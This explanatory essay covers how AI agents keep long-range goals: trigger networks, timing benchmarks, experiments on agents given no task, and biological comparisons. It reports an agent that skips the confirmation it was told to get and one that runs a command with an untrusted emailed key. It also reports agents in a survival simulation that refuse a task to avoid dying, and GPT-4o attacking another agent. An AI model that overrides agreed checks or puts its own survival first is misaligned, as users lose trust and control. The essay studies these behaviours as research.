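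A language model can monitor for the right moment to act only if the harness keeps calling it. One desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds whether it can help, which amounts to 5,760 checks a day. If each check used 10,000 tokens of recent activity, the model would process 57.6 million tokens a day, and most checks would lead to no action.

*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a much smaller network, with 1.16 million trainable parameters. The network represents a user's activity as a graph. The points in the graph are events, such as edits or web searches, and the files, applications and web pages they involve. Each event is linked to the items it involves and to the events just before and after it. Two edits to the same script are therefore connected through the script, even if the user did other work between them.

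The network passes information along the links three times, then calculates the probability that the latest event warrants help. If the probability is 0.5 or higher, the harness calls the language model and gives it the activity history with up to 20 items that the network identifies as relevant. One decision takes about 11 milliseconds on a server, so checking every 15 seconds takes about a minute of computation a day.

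The small network raised the F1 scores of all 14 language models tested, by 16.7 points on average. The gains ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 to 46.0 for Qwen3-8B. On its own, Qwen3-8B almost never missed an opportunity, but only 15% of its suggestions were right. The network raised that share to 57%.

Most of the improvement came from changes other than better timing, including changes to the language model's input. When Liu and colleagues kept the selected items and the new prompt but called the language model after every event, the average score was only 3.2 points lower than with the full system. The small network was still better than the language models it replaced at ranking the moments that needed help, and skipping the other moments saved calls.

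The results may not apply to work where few events need a response. Most of the labelled events in the training data called for help, but a healthy login system could produce thousands that don't. The network also bases its decisions on recent activity, so it would have no basis for calling the agent about a certificate that somebody mentioned two months earlier, unless a developer added such commitments to the graph.

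The best trigger depends on what the agent is waiting for. A stored alarm is enough for a known date, and a simple rule can respond when more than 5% of logins fail. A small trained network could pick out unusual patterns in a data stream too large for a language model to read. A language model is most useful when the decision depends on meaning, such as whether an email from a supplier implies that its service will shut down.

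### How to judge good timing

Many tasks can be done correctly at any time within a certain period. If a certificate expires on the 14th and the company can renew it from the 1st, an agent that renews it on the 9th is as punctual as one that renews it on the 10th. A test that accepts only the 10th would wrongly fail the first agent.

In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when they trained a model to suggest actions during customer-support and home-loan conversations. A language model first read each complete conversation and marked the range of turns in which each action would have been reasonable. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward timely suggestions. One of their measures gives credit for any action suggested before the end of its range, even if the range hasn't started yet. Used alone, it would encourage the model to suggest everything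 immediately, so they combined it with measures of whether the action was correct and whether it was needed. They report significantly better timing, with actions about as accurate as those of leading alternatives.

Good timing can also mean putting off useful work. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, a set of ten simulated scenarios that each last seven to ten days. Agents have to anticipate needs, put urgent work first and postpone tasks that compete for limited resources. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7% on timing, and the other eight models scored below 20%. Moving Claude Opus 5 from the Claude Code harness to OpenClaw raised its timing score by 21.1%, so the score depends partly on the software around the model. The main tests ran with extended reasoning switched off, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had substantial weaknesses when it was on.

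An agent's timing can matter more to people than whether it gets the work right the first time. Oh and colleagues gave 30 students and professionals who were familiar with AI agents scenarios in which an agent helps a user. Only 26.7% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the user's current work, but 97.8% accepted work the agent did while the user was away, even though the result needed correcting the next morning.

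Participants also cared whether the agent asked before acting. In one scenario, a user told an agent to get confirmation before adding study sessions to a calendar, and the agent later added a correct session without asking. Across the scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an agent overstepped in this way, and rose by only 1.27 when it returned to the agreed behaviour. Participants were reacting to written scenarios, not to agents they had used for months, but the results suggest that an agent that renews a certificate on the right day could lose the company's trust if it was supposed to ask first.

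## What do agents do when they are given no task?

A heartbeat can call the agent on the login job when nothing is wrong or due. Several research groups have studied what models do in this situation by running them repeatedly without a task.

### Eighteen runs without an assignment

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built a harness that called the model again each time it finished a response and passed that response on as a note for the next cycle. The agent had a memory that lasted across cycles and could message a human operator, who replied briefly. It couldn't run code or change anything outside the experiment. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

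All 18 agents found something to do, and their activity followed three patterns:

- **Projects over many cycles.** An agent running on OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies and invented a search algorithm in which ants also leave repellent trails. It worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program it couldn't run and looked for bugs by reading the code.
- **Inquiry into its own processes.** A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its notes about itself instead, and then redesigned the experiment to predict only the general type of action.
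- **Recursive conceptual writing.** A Claude Opus 4.1 agent moved from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness, applying each to its own existence.

| Model | Projects | Inquiry into its own processes | Conceptual writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
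| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the models followed the same pattern in every run. The low temperature probably contributed to this. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and Szeider kept it between 0 and 0.2, so runs of the same model would tend to be similar. Three runs per model are also too few to establish a fixed tendency.

No agent tried to persist beyond the end of its session or complained about existing in separate cycles. The agents had no tools for escaping, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence of what they would do with more freedom. However, they could have asked the operator for more capabilities, including tools, and none did.

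The system prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", with the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". Even an invitation to act freely is a prompt, and this one came close to making exploration the task. In a later lecture, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) claimed that whatever emerged came from the model. The claim is reasonable for the differences between models, since they all received the same prompt, but not for the fact that they all kept exploring.

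The agents' own explanations don't settle the matter. The Gemini agent attributed its failed prediction to "a strong internal pull" towards its notes. In another of Szeider's experiments, agents attempted an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was on a seven-point scale. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points after the agents used a tool that was described as restoring their equilibrium but did nothing.

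### Reading without acting

Other models are much less active when they have no task. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten mostly small or older models in folders based on public-service work, such as a hospital's staffing plans. The files contained unresolved problems, including pending reviews and gaps in the records. Agents had up to 50 turns and received either an open prompt, such as "Do what you want", or an explicit request for a summary. Later runs used a prompt between these extremes.

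| Prompt | Agents that read the records | Agents that produced a file or set themselves a task |
|---|---|---|
| Three open prompts | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
| Write a short summary of the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

In 80.3% of the open runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit, often rereading files. In 32.4%, it said it needed an instruction. The harness offered no way to ask anyone, so an agent that would have asked a colleague counted as inactive. Nothing in the folders changed during a run either, so an agent that responds well to events would look passive.

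Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4. In this one, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. Szeider's harness ran it in a loop with no stopping point, so some of the persistence in those runs came from the loop.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded two of the open prompts without changing their meaning, and Llama 3.1 8B produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording. With the college records, Qwen2.5 7B's output stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under one prompt, 0% under one rewording of it and 100% under another.

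The request to see what needs doing is closest to the standing instruction an agent might receive on the login job. Nine of the models worked on one of the unresolved problems in only 3.1% of the runs with this request. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model that Kozachek and Srivastava added for this test, did so in 87%, but in 35% of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Newer models may therefore take much more initiative and have more opportunities to make mistakes.

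### Agents that invent their own tasks

A developer can also make inventing tasks an explicit part of an agent's loop. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had an agent propose a task, attempt it and store what it learned for later runs. The agent could solve tasks it had set itself and reuse stored information. However, it tended to generate the same kinds of task repeatedly, depended heavily on the wording of its prompt and couldn't form a representation of itself. The study was qualitative, so it gives no rates for these problems.

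A richer environment and a stronger model produced more varied activity. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring, but no score or goal. Every hour the harness restored the island and cleared the agent's context, leaving only its files. The agents built towers, climbed, tested the island's physics and invented versions of bowling and basketball.

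One agent used the blocks to draw a figure in each of 25 consecutive hourly sessions. It began each session by checking its list of earlier figures and choosing a new one. Notes can evidently sustain a project an agent chose for itself, much as they sustain an assigned one.

The agents' notes also helped when they later received tasks. When told to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island. One experienced agent knew how to make extra blocks by throwing the rock. After the researchers deleted that technique from its notes, it built two towers, down from six.

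These agents were strongly encouraged to be active. The harness started each session with the message "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. A file described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, and Cloos and colleagues say they asked it "to be curious and to explore". They ran five more agents without that file and with a shorter prompt, but those agents also ran only when the harness called them. Some agents occasionally answered repeated requests to continue with just a full stop each time, which was about as close to inactivity as the harness allowed.

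### Paying for its own upkeep

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. Every call to a model cost money from a fixed budget, initially $600, and the researchers defined running out as death. The agents had a practical reason to find work because they had to earn at least as much as they spent to keep running indefinitely.

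From 9 May the researchers paid the agents an allowance of $15 a day, and the agents still depended on it in mid-June. The only income an agent earned was $5, from a stranger who bought a collection of its essays. Part of the difficulty was that many websites require phone verification or tests designed to keep software out. Masumori and colleagues also conclude that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding the problems it needs to solve to survive.

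One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another wrote a blog and a small game. Together, the agents developed a system in which they vouched for one another's continuity by signing records of their memories. They also made mistakes. For example, one accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender.

The designers supplied much of what kept the agents running, including the heartbeat, money, online accounts and repairs. They also added new tools and background processes during the experiment, often at the agents' request. The researchers eventually let the agents change their own heartbeat interval. In an early phase with a heartbeat every five minutes, one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

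At first the agents mostly reacted to messages. In late April the researchers removed a default instruction telling the agents they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation, and began describing them as artificial life living in the real world. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new description. They counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so messages sent after a heartbeat could qualify.

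### Do agents put survival before their task?

An earlier simulation directly tested whether agents would protect themselves at the expense of an assignment. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapted Sugarscape, a computer model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In the adapted version, language-model agents moved around, collected energy and died if it ran out. The prompt contained no instruction to survive.

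In one test, the researchers told each agent to collect a treasure to the north. The route was safe in one version, but in the other the agent had to cross an area of poison, and the prompt warned that the agent would die soon after stepping into it.

| Model | Compliance on the safe route | Compliance with poison in the way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
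| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

The fall from 100% to 33% therefore applies to three of the eight models, while three larger ones always complied. The published averages imply six trials per condition, so 33% is two of six trials.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the refusals to a survival heuristic learned from human writing, in which people usually consider their own survival when they make decisions. Another explanation is that the model imitates stories. The prompt describes a world in which agents can "attack and kill" one another and die when their energy runs out, and many stories that begin this way continue with a struggle to survive.

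The set-up may also have made refusal a sensible response to the task. The three models that always complied advanced 6.7 steps north on average in the poison version, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so they apparently died before reaching the treasure. If an agent expects to die on the way, turning back doesn't reduce its chance of completing the task, so a refusal doesn't show that it values survival more than the task.

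A second test placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in five of six trials. When the researchers added one sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in only one. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from three attacks to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in three trials with or without the added sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy.

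Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But a model imitating a survival story could also behave differently once the prompt turned the story into a game. The two explanations overlap, because a model would learn both a survival heuristic and survival stories from the same human texts. However, a general heuristic should carry over to a wider range of new situations than imitation. A better test would describe the agent's end in neutral terms, such as saying that the harness will stop calling it, and repeat the choice in several unrelated settings. Self-protection that persisted across all of them would favour a general heuristic.

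The results so far show that the setting strongly affects behavior, but they don't rule out the heuristic. The models in the simulation date from 2024 and 2025. OpenLife put newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, under financial pressure, and Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment. That deployment was closely supervised and involved a different kind of threat, so it isn't a substitute for repeating the simulation with newer models.

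### Where the next call came from

| Experiment | What called the model | What the prompt encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Szeider | A loop, after every response | Continuous exploration |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | A loop of up to 50 turns | Anything from free choice to a set task |
| Cloos and colleagues | "Begin", then automatic requests to continue | Curiosity, in the main runs |
| OpenLife | A heartbeat and incoming messages | Living as artificial life, from late April |
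| Sugarscape simulation | The simulation, at every step | No stated goal, except in the treasure test |

These experiments can show what a model does once something calls it repeatedly. Given the same prompt, some models start projects, some write about themselves and others wait for instructions. A developer who leaves an agent running between tasks should know which of these to expect.

The experiments can't show that a model would start by itself, because the harness made every call to the model. Longer runs or stronger models wouldn't change this. A more informative test would call an agent once with no task, give it a tool for scheduling its next run, and see whether it used the tool. OpenLife came closest to this by letting agents adjust their heartbeat, the timer that triggers their runs, but the timer was already running. If an agent scheduled every later run itself, that would show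 it can keep itself going after the first call.

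## How do people and animals keep long-range goals going?

Suppose the company in the login example gives the three-month job to a human engineer instead. She sleeps every night, spends much of each day on other things and can think about only a small part of the project at once. She doesn't need a harness to call her, but she needs food, sleep, a calendar and perhaps a colleague who asks about the certificate.

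### Activity without a stimulus

Neurons can fire without outside stimulation. A neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane and fires an electrical pulse when that voltage passes a threshold. In some neurons, charged atoms leak steadily through the membrane and push the voltage back up to the threshold after every pulse, so the cell fires in a regular rhythm with no input. Many others fire because their neighbours excite them, and a loop of such cells can stay active after the original stimulus ends.

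Hans Berger, who introduced electrical recording from the human scalp in 1929, expected mental work to add only a little to the brain's ongoing activity. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, reviews evidence that supports him. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and a task often raises the brain's consumption by less than 5%. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, also estimate the increase at about 5%. They put the brain's power use at roughly 17 watts, so concentrating on a hard problem takes less than one extra watt.

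These figures measure energy use, much of which has nothing to do with goals. In grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their connections, signalling uses about 70% of the energy, and the rest keeps the cells alive and ready to fire. In white matter, which consists of long fibres, signalling uses only 18%. Jamadar and colleagues add that much of the activity, such as strengthening memories, isn't tied to the task at hand.

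The spontaneous activity is organised, however. When anaesthetised cats were shown no image, their visual cortex sometimes produced patterns that closely resembled those produced by looking at lines of a particular orientation. In people, activity in distant brain areas rises and falls together at rest, during sleep and under anaesthesia. Raichle concludes that daydreaming is unlikely to be the main cause. He suggests that the activity keeps the brain prepared for what it may have to do next. This fits the evidence but is harder to test than the energy figures.

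*Neuroscience of Behavior* (2025) goes further and describes ongoing activity as continuously maintaining plans and goals. This is plausible over seconds, as when a person waits for a signal to press a button, but it doesn't explain well how the engineer keeps a goal for three months. *Synapses* (2022) notes that a general anaesthetic greatly reduces the brain's energy use, yet patients still intend to finish the same projects when they wake, so something other than continuous firing must preserve those intentions.

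### Hunger and the body clock

Some behaviour starts with a change in the body. The best-studied example involves AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. As an animal goes without food, its body produces more of the hormone ghrelin, which excites these cells, and less leptin and insulin, which inhibit them. The cells become more active, and the animal looks for food. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation of AgRP neural activity* (2023) cites an experiment in which researchers used light to switch the cells on in well-fed mice. The mice performed a learned series of actions that they had previously used to get food only when hungry.

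AgRP neurons, which drive feeding, fall quiet within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before the first bite, according to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019). It was therefore unclear how they could make the animal eat. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) provides evidence that the hunger signal outlasts the firing that produces it. Researchers stimulated the neurons before the animals could eat, then stopped. One minute of stimulation was enough to increase later eating, and after 30 to 60 minutes of stimulation, the animals ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight.

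Hunger returns every day without a reminder, though it isn't a long-range goal because it ends with a meal. The daily rhythm of sleep and waking also has an internal source, the circadian clock. In mammals, the clock's main part is a cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus called the suprachiasmatic nucleus. Proteins in each cell switch on certain genes, and the proteins those genes make build up over several hours and then switch the genes off. As these proteins break down, the genes become active again. The whole cycle takes about a day.

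Ralph and colleagues showed in 1990 that this cluster sets the length of a hamster's daily cycle. They gave hamsters whose clocks no longer worked cells from this cluster in mutant hamsters with a cycle of about 20 hours. The recipients then followed a 20-hour cycle too.

Light keeps the body clock aligned with the 24-hour day. Czeisler and colleagues found in 1999 that the human clock, measured without its normal daily light signal, has an average period of 24.18 hours. With that period, the engineer's clock would run about 11 minutes later each day and be about 16 hours behind after three months. Morning light normally corrects the error, and an alarm clock wakes her on days when she has to get up earlier than she naturally would.

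### What stays in mind and what stays in the brain

Working memory, the information a person can keep available for immediate use, is small. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Cowan estimated its capacity at about four chunks when people can't rehearse or regroup the material. A chunk is a set of items that a person treats as one, so the twelve letters of three familiar words may count as only three chunks. Expertise helps because it produces larger chunks. An experienced engineer might remember "expired certificate" as one item, while a beginner would have to remember several symptoms.

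Most of what the engineer knows about the project is stored in her synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. If a signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already strongly active, calcium enters the cell at that synapse. The cell then adds receptors there, so later signals have a larger effect. A change that lasts for days also requires new proteins, and often a larger synapse. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (2024) traces the modern idea of a physical memory trace to Richard Semon, who in 1904 defined it as a lasting but mostly latent change left by a stimulus. The engineer can therefore go weeks without thinking about why she rejected a repair and still remember the reason.

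This storage needs constant upkeep. Raichle quotes the neuroscientist Eve Marder, who points out that neurons can live for decades, but many of their proteins last only minutes, days or weeks before the cell replaces them. This raises the puzzle of how a memory lasts when the parts that hold it keep being replaced.

New memories of events depend at first on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. Over the following days to years, partly during sleep, the brain reactivates the patterns of activity that the events produced. Connections in the cortex gradually change, and many memories come to depend less on the hippocampus. Psychologists call this consolidation. Mixing old patterns with new ones may also protect earlier knowledge, much as replaying old data does when developers train a neural network. Cases of amnesia show that skills and habits depend largely on other brain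 structures.

### Goals without new memories

Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., had severe epilepsy. When he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The operation reduced his seizures, but he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. He could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*

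His reasoning and personality remained intact. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he didn't recognise the hospital staff and couldn't find his way to the bathroom, but later learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day. *Learning to remember* notes that he also learned to draw while watching his hand in a mirror. The division isn't perfectly clean. Later research on similar patients has also found some impairment of working memory, which *A cognitive nose* (2025) describes as less severe than their loss of long-term memory.

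H.M. could pursue a goal when his surroundings showed him what to do next. He enjoyed crosswords, in which the half-filled grid shows what remains. Milner, Corkin and Teuber reported in 1968 that after six months of simple assembly work at a rehabilitation centre, he couldn't describe the place, the job or the route there. Other people kept the long-range project going by bringing him to work each day and giving him the materials.

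Clive Wearing, a British conductor and musicologist, developed profound amnesia in 1985 after a brain infection. He has often believed that he has just woken from a long period of unconsciousness. He could still play the piano and conduct, since each bar of a familiar piece leads to the next. For years he kept a diary in which he repeatedly wrote that he was now awake for the first time, and he crossed out earlier entries where he had written the same thing. He could read those entries, but he didn't accept them as a record of his own experience.

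With the right habits, a person with amnesia can make much better use of such records. In 1997, Wilson and colleagues described J.C., who as a young man lost the ability to form new memories of events. He built up a system of notebooks, recordings and watch alarms that let him live alone and run a small business. The three cases suggest that someone can follow a project for months without forming new memories of it, but only if other people or dependable records supply the missing information. They can't show exactly how much the hippocampus contributes, because the damage differed in each case and, in H.M. and Wearing, extended beyond the hippocampus.

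### Remembering to act

People with healthy memories also forget what they meant to do. Some prospective memory tasks, such as passing on a message when a colleague walks in, are cued by an event. If the event is part of what the person is already doing, the intention may simply come to mind. Other tasks are cued by a time and usually require the person to keep checking a clock.

*Virtual week and actual week* (Rendell and Craik, 2000) introduced a board game to study this. Players roll a die to move through the hours of a simulated week, and must remember errands while making everyday choices. Liu and Gabriel adapted the game for PM-Bench but changed the tasks and scoring, so scores for people and models are not directly comparable.

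Children's scores on one version rise steadily from age 7 to 11 and level off at about 12, with occasional errors, according to *Prospective memory in the developmental age* (2024). Young adults usually do better than older ones, but the gap depends on the task. In *Age and individual differences in prospective memory during a Virtual Week* (2010), 106 people aged 18 to 22 or 61 to 87 played the game. The age gap was smaller for errands that recurred every day, and scores improved over the week, which suggests remembering had become partly habitual.

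In *Regularity effect in prospective memory during aging* (2016), Blondelle, Hainselin and colleagues tested 69 adults on 21 daily and 13 one-off activities. The over-65s did worse than the youngest group only on the one-off activities. All age groups found those harder, and the published statistics imply a gap of roughly 37 percentage points between the two kinds of activity. In the login job, dealing with the certificate is a one-off activity, while reading the morning's error log would soon become a daily one.

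Small changes in a task affect success so much that no single rate describes an age group. Even a trivial request can have a low success rate. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* (2008) lists a 1987 study in a natural setting in which only half of 138 younger adults carried out a small task involving the date on a questionnaire.

The age difference often reverses in daily life. When Rendell and Craik gave people similar errands in a real week, the older adults generally did better. *Aging and prospective memory* (Rendell and Thomson, 1999) asked 380 people in their 20s, in their 60s or over 80 to log the time at four set moments a day for a week, and older people again did better than the young. Blondelle and colleagues mention possible reasons, including more frequent use of external aids, a better understanding of one's own memory and differences in lifestyle. A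 real-life score may therefore reflect a person's diary and routine as well as their memory.

People can also prepare a cue by making an if-then plan, such as "If I finish Monday's meeting, I will check the certificate." Koo, Neumann and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of implementation intentions on prospective memory*, cite an analysis of 94 studies in which such plans improved goal achievement by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. In their own experiment with 107 adults, a single training session produced no significant overall benefit and did not help with a similar task a week later. People may need more practice with the method, or a cue they are sure to encounter.

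Remembering a goal doesn't help much if a person keeps reconsidering it. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between two goals and then learned what each would take to achieve. Adults and children mostly kept to their first choice, although they had invested nothing in it. In another experiment, people increasingly ignored information about alternatives as they made progress, but still noticed when their own goal lost value.

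Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness saves the effort of constant deliberation and protects a plan from passing temptations. It can also motivate people when the reward is distant. They note that people are often flexible about means and rigid about ends. For example, a cook who can't find lasagne sheets may drive to another shop before considering a different dish. The same tendency can keep someone working on a project long after it stops serving its purpose.

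### Long journeys and suspended lives

Animals can sustain a behaviour for months without any evidence of an explicit plan. In the 1950s, the ornithologist Albert Perdeck caught more than 11,000 starlings as they migrated through the Netherlands and released them in Switzerland. Adults changed direction and headed for their usual winter range in northern France and southern England. Young birds on their first migration kept flying in the original direction, and many ended up in southern France and Spain. The adults' correction suggests they had learned something about the destination, but a young starling can apparently complete its journey by flying in an inherited direction for a certain time.

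Internal timing also contributes. Garden warblers caged under a constant day length still become restless at night in a yearly rhythm, although the rhythm gradually drifts from the calendar without seasonal light to correct it. Among monarch butterflies in eastern North America, one generation flies thousands of kilometres to Mexico for the winter, and the return to the northern end of the range takes several generations. No butterfly completes the circuit, so the yearly pattern can't depend on any one butterfly planning the whole journey.

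Nor does survival require constant activity, as animals that interrupt most of their bodily processes show.

| Animal | What slows or stops | What starts it again |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic ground squirrel | Body temperature can fall below 0 °C during months of hibernation | An internal process rewarms it for less than a day every two or three weeks |
| Wood frog | Heartbeat and breathing stop, and much of its body water freezes | Warmer weather thaws it |
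| Tardigrade, a microscopic animal | Metabolism falls below 0.01% of its normal rate when it dries out | Water |

The squirrel rewarms in a dark burrow without any outside signal, but a dried tardigrade stays inactive until water reaches it. In 2016, Japanese researchers reported reviving tardigrades from Antarctic moss that had been frozen for about 30 years. One later laid eggs that hatched.

Studies disagree on whether memories survive hibernation. European ground squirrels that had hibernated did worse on tasks they had learned beforehand than squirrels kept warm through the winter, but a later study found that Alpine marmots still remembered their tasks after hibernating. In 2015, Vita-More and Barranco trained young roundworms to respond to a smell, preserved them at the temperature of liquid nitrogen and then revived them. The worms still showed the learned response, although a preference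 for one smell is a much simpler memory than a goal.

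## Do these limits make AI agents different in kind from biological agents?

An AI agent does nothing between runs until the harness calls the model. A pause that only an outside event can end isn't enough to set AI agents apart from biological ones, because a dried tardigrade also does nothing until water reaches it, and it is still an animal. Longer context windows, better notes and more reliable timers could shrink a difference in degree, but some philosophers and biologists argue that there is a difference in kind, which these improvements would not remove.

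### Three conditions for autonomous agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, make the case in detail. They start from what many earlier definitions of an agent have in common, "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms", and derive three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
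- **Normativity.** What the system needs to keep going determines what is good or bad for it, so its standards come from its own make-up.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system regulates its dealings with the world by those standards, and is the source of its own behaviour.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its membrane and the molecules that keep the metabolism running. That chemistry makes sugar good for the bacterium and some other substances poisonous, and the bacterium moves accordingly. Interactional asymmetry is a separate condition because an interaction can serve a patient's needs without the patient acting, as when a nurse cares for someone in hospital.

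Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model does not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry.

| Condition | Their view of the model | Limit that bears on it | What a complete agent system adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | People produce and maintain it, and its own activity leaves no trace in it | Lasting memory is outside the model | Notes that change as it works |
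| Normativity | Its standards come from training and prompts | None directly | A stored goal, usually one that a person supplied |
| Interactional asymmetry | It reacts to input, although its output becomes part of its next input | The model computes only when called | Timers and runs that the agent schedules itself |

None of the conditions directly concerns the size of the context window, and people also have a small working memory. On this account, an agent with an unlimited window, perfect records and full control of its own timer would still lack standards of its own, because its goals would still come from training and instructions. The strongest case for a difference in kind therefore doesn't depend on the three limits.

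Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that ChatGPT doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone asks about them, but coding agents now routinely run tests, see them fail and repair the code without a user pointing out the failure. The main claim still holds, though, because someone other than the agent set the standard that the tests should pass.

The individuality condition doesn't require metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a person's habits can form a network that sustains itself. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher writes philosophy, which strengthens the habits that make her one. The island agent that drew a new figure every hour had something similar on a small scale, since its growing list of figures led it to draw the next one. But nothing else about the agent would have broken down if it had stopped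 drawing, whereas in their view a real agent is always at risk of falling apart unless it acts.

They don't rule out digital agency in the future, but they suggest that its absence may be a useful safety feature, because a system that can create its own norms may revolt as well as accept commands.

### Organisms that make themselves

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that organisms, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the regulated fluid inside the cell. Transport across the membrane keeps that fluid stable, and this transport depends on a membrane and proteins that the cell has already made. These processes help maintain one another, and the cell's most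 basic goal is to keep them going. Jaeger argues that an algorithm has no comparable goal because its goals "are ultimately always imposed from outside".

Jaeger adds that computers are designed to keep software separate from hardware, while cells have no such separation. The enzymes that read a cell's DNA are themselves made by reading that DNA. A language model, by contrast, can run on different servers from one call to the next, and it doesn't produce any of them. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, but he argues that the simulation must leave out part of what an organism can do.

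He also claims that algorithms live in a "small world" of explicit, well-defined data, while organisms face problems that are ambiguous or have no exact definition. Today's agents don't fit this contrast well. An agent on the login job receives its input as neatly encoded tokens, but "keep logins working" is not a well-defined problem. When asked only to see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually tackled an unresolved problem without needing a precise definition to begin, though it often made mistakes.

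In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) compare brains and computers. Their question is about consciousness, but two of their points bear on agency. They describe the brain's spontaneous activity as modulating perception rather than being mere noise, so the same information can affect one person differently at different times. They also note that about half of a person's synaptic connections form after birth, over roughly 25 years, so each brain's wiring reflects an individual history.

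A model with fixed weights assigns the same probabilities to the next token whenever it receives the same text, however many calls came before. Random sampling can vary its answers but carries nothing over from earlier calls. The complete login system does respond differently in its third month, because its notes have changed. Its history reaches the model only as text in the prompt, while the engineer's history has changed her brain.

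### How much support may an agent need?

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a self-sustaining system can depend on outside help. Every known organism does. People can't make some of the amino acids they need, and viruses rely on a host's entire metabolism. A language model's dependence on electricity and data centres is therefore not enough to rule it out as self-sustaining.

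Hintze also tested whether language models can produce offspring. A short program, which he calls the genome, trained a small model to output a copy of that same program. Software ran the copy, which trained the next model, and so on. The first genome was 1,791 bytes and defined a model with about 1.2 million weights. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring genomes were exact copies. The changes in the rest were all fatal. When Hintze added harmless comments to the program, however, a model passed on a changed comment to its descendants.

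Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genome. When Hintze asked nine leading models for one, five also produced a genome whose offspring could reproduce. Reproducing by teaching offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. But the small models show that software can take part in its own production, which weakens any claim that self-production is impossible in principle.

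Hintze's models don't meet Jaeger's standard, however, because they produce successors but don't repair themselves, whereas a cell continually replaces its own parts. Agents on long projects currently neither produce successors nor repair themselves. They may edit their notes and even parts of their harness, but their weights don't change and people maintain the machines.

### Accounts that include AI agents

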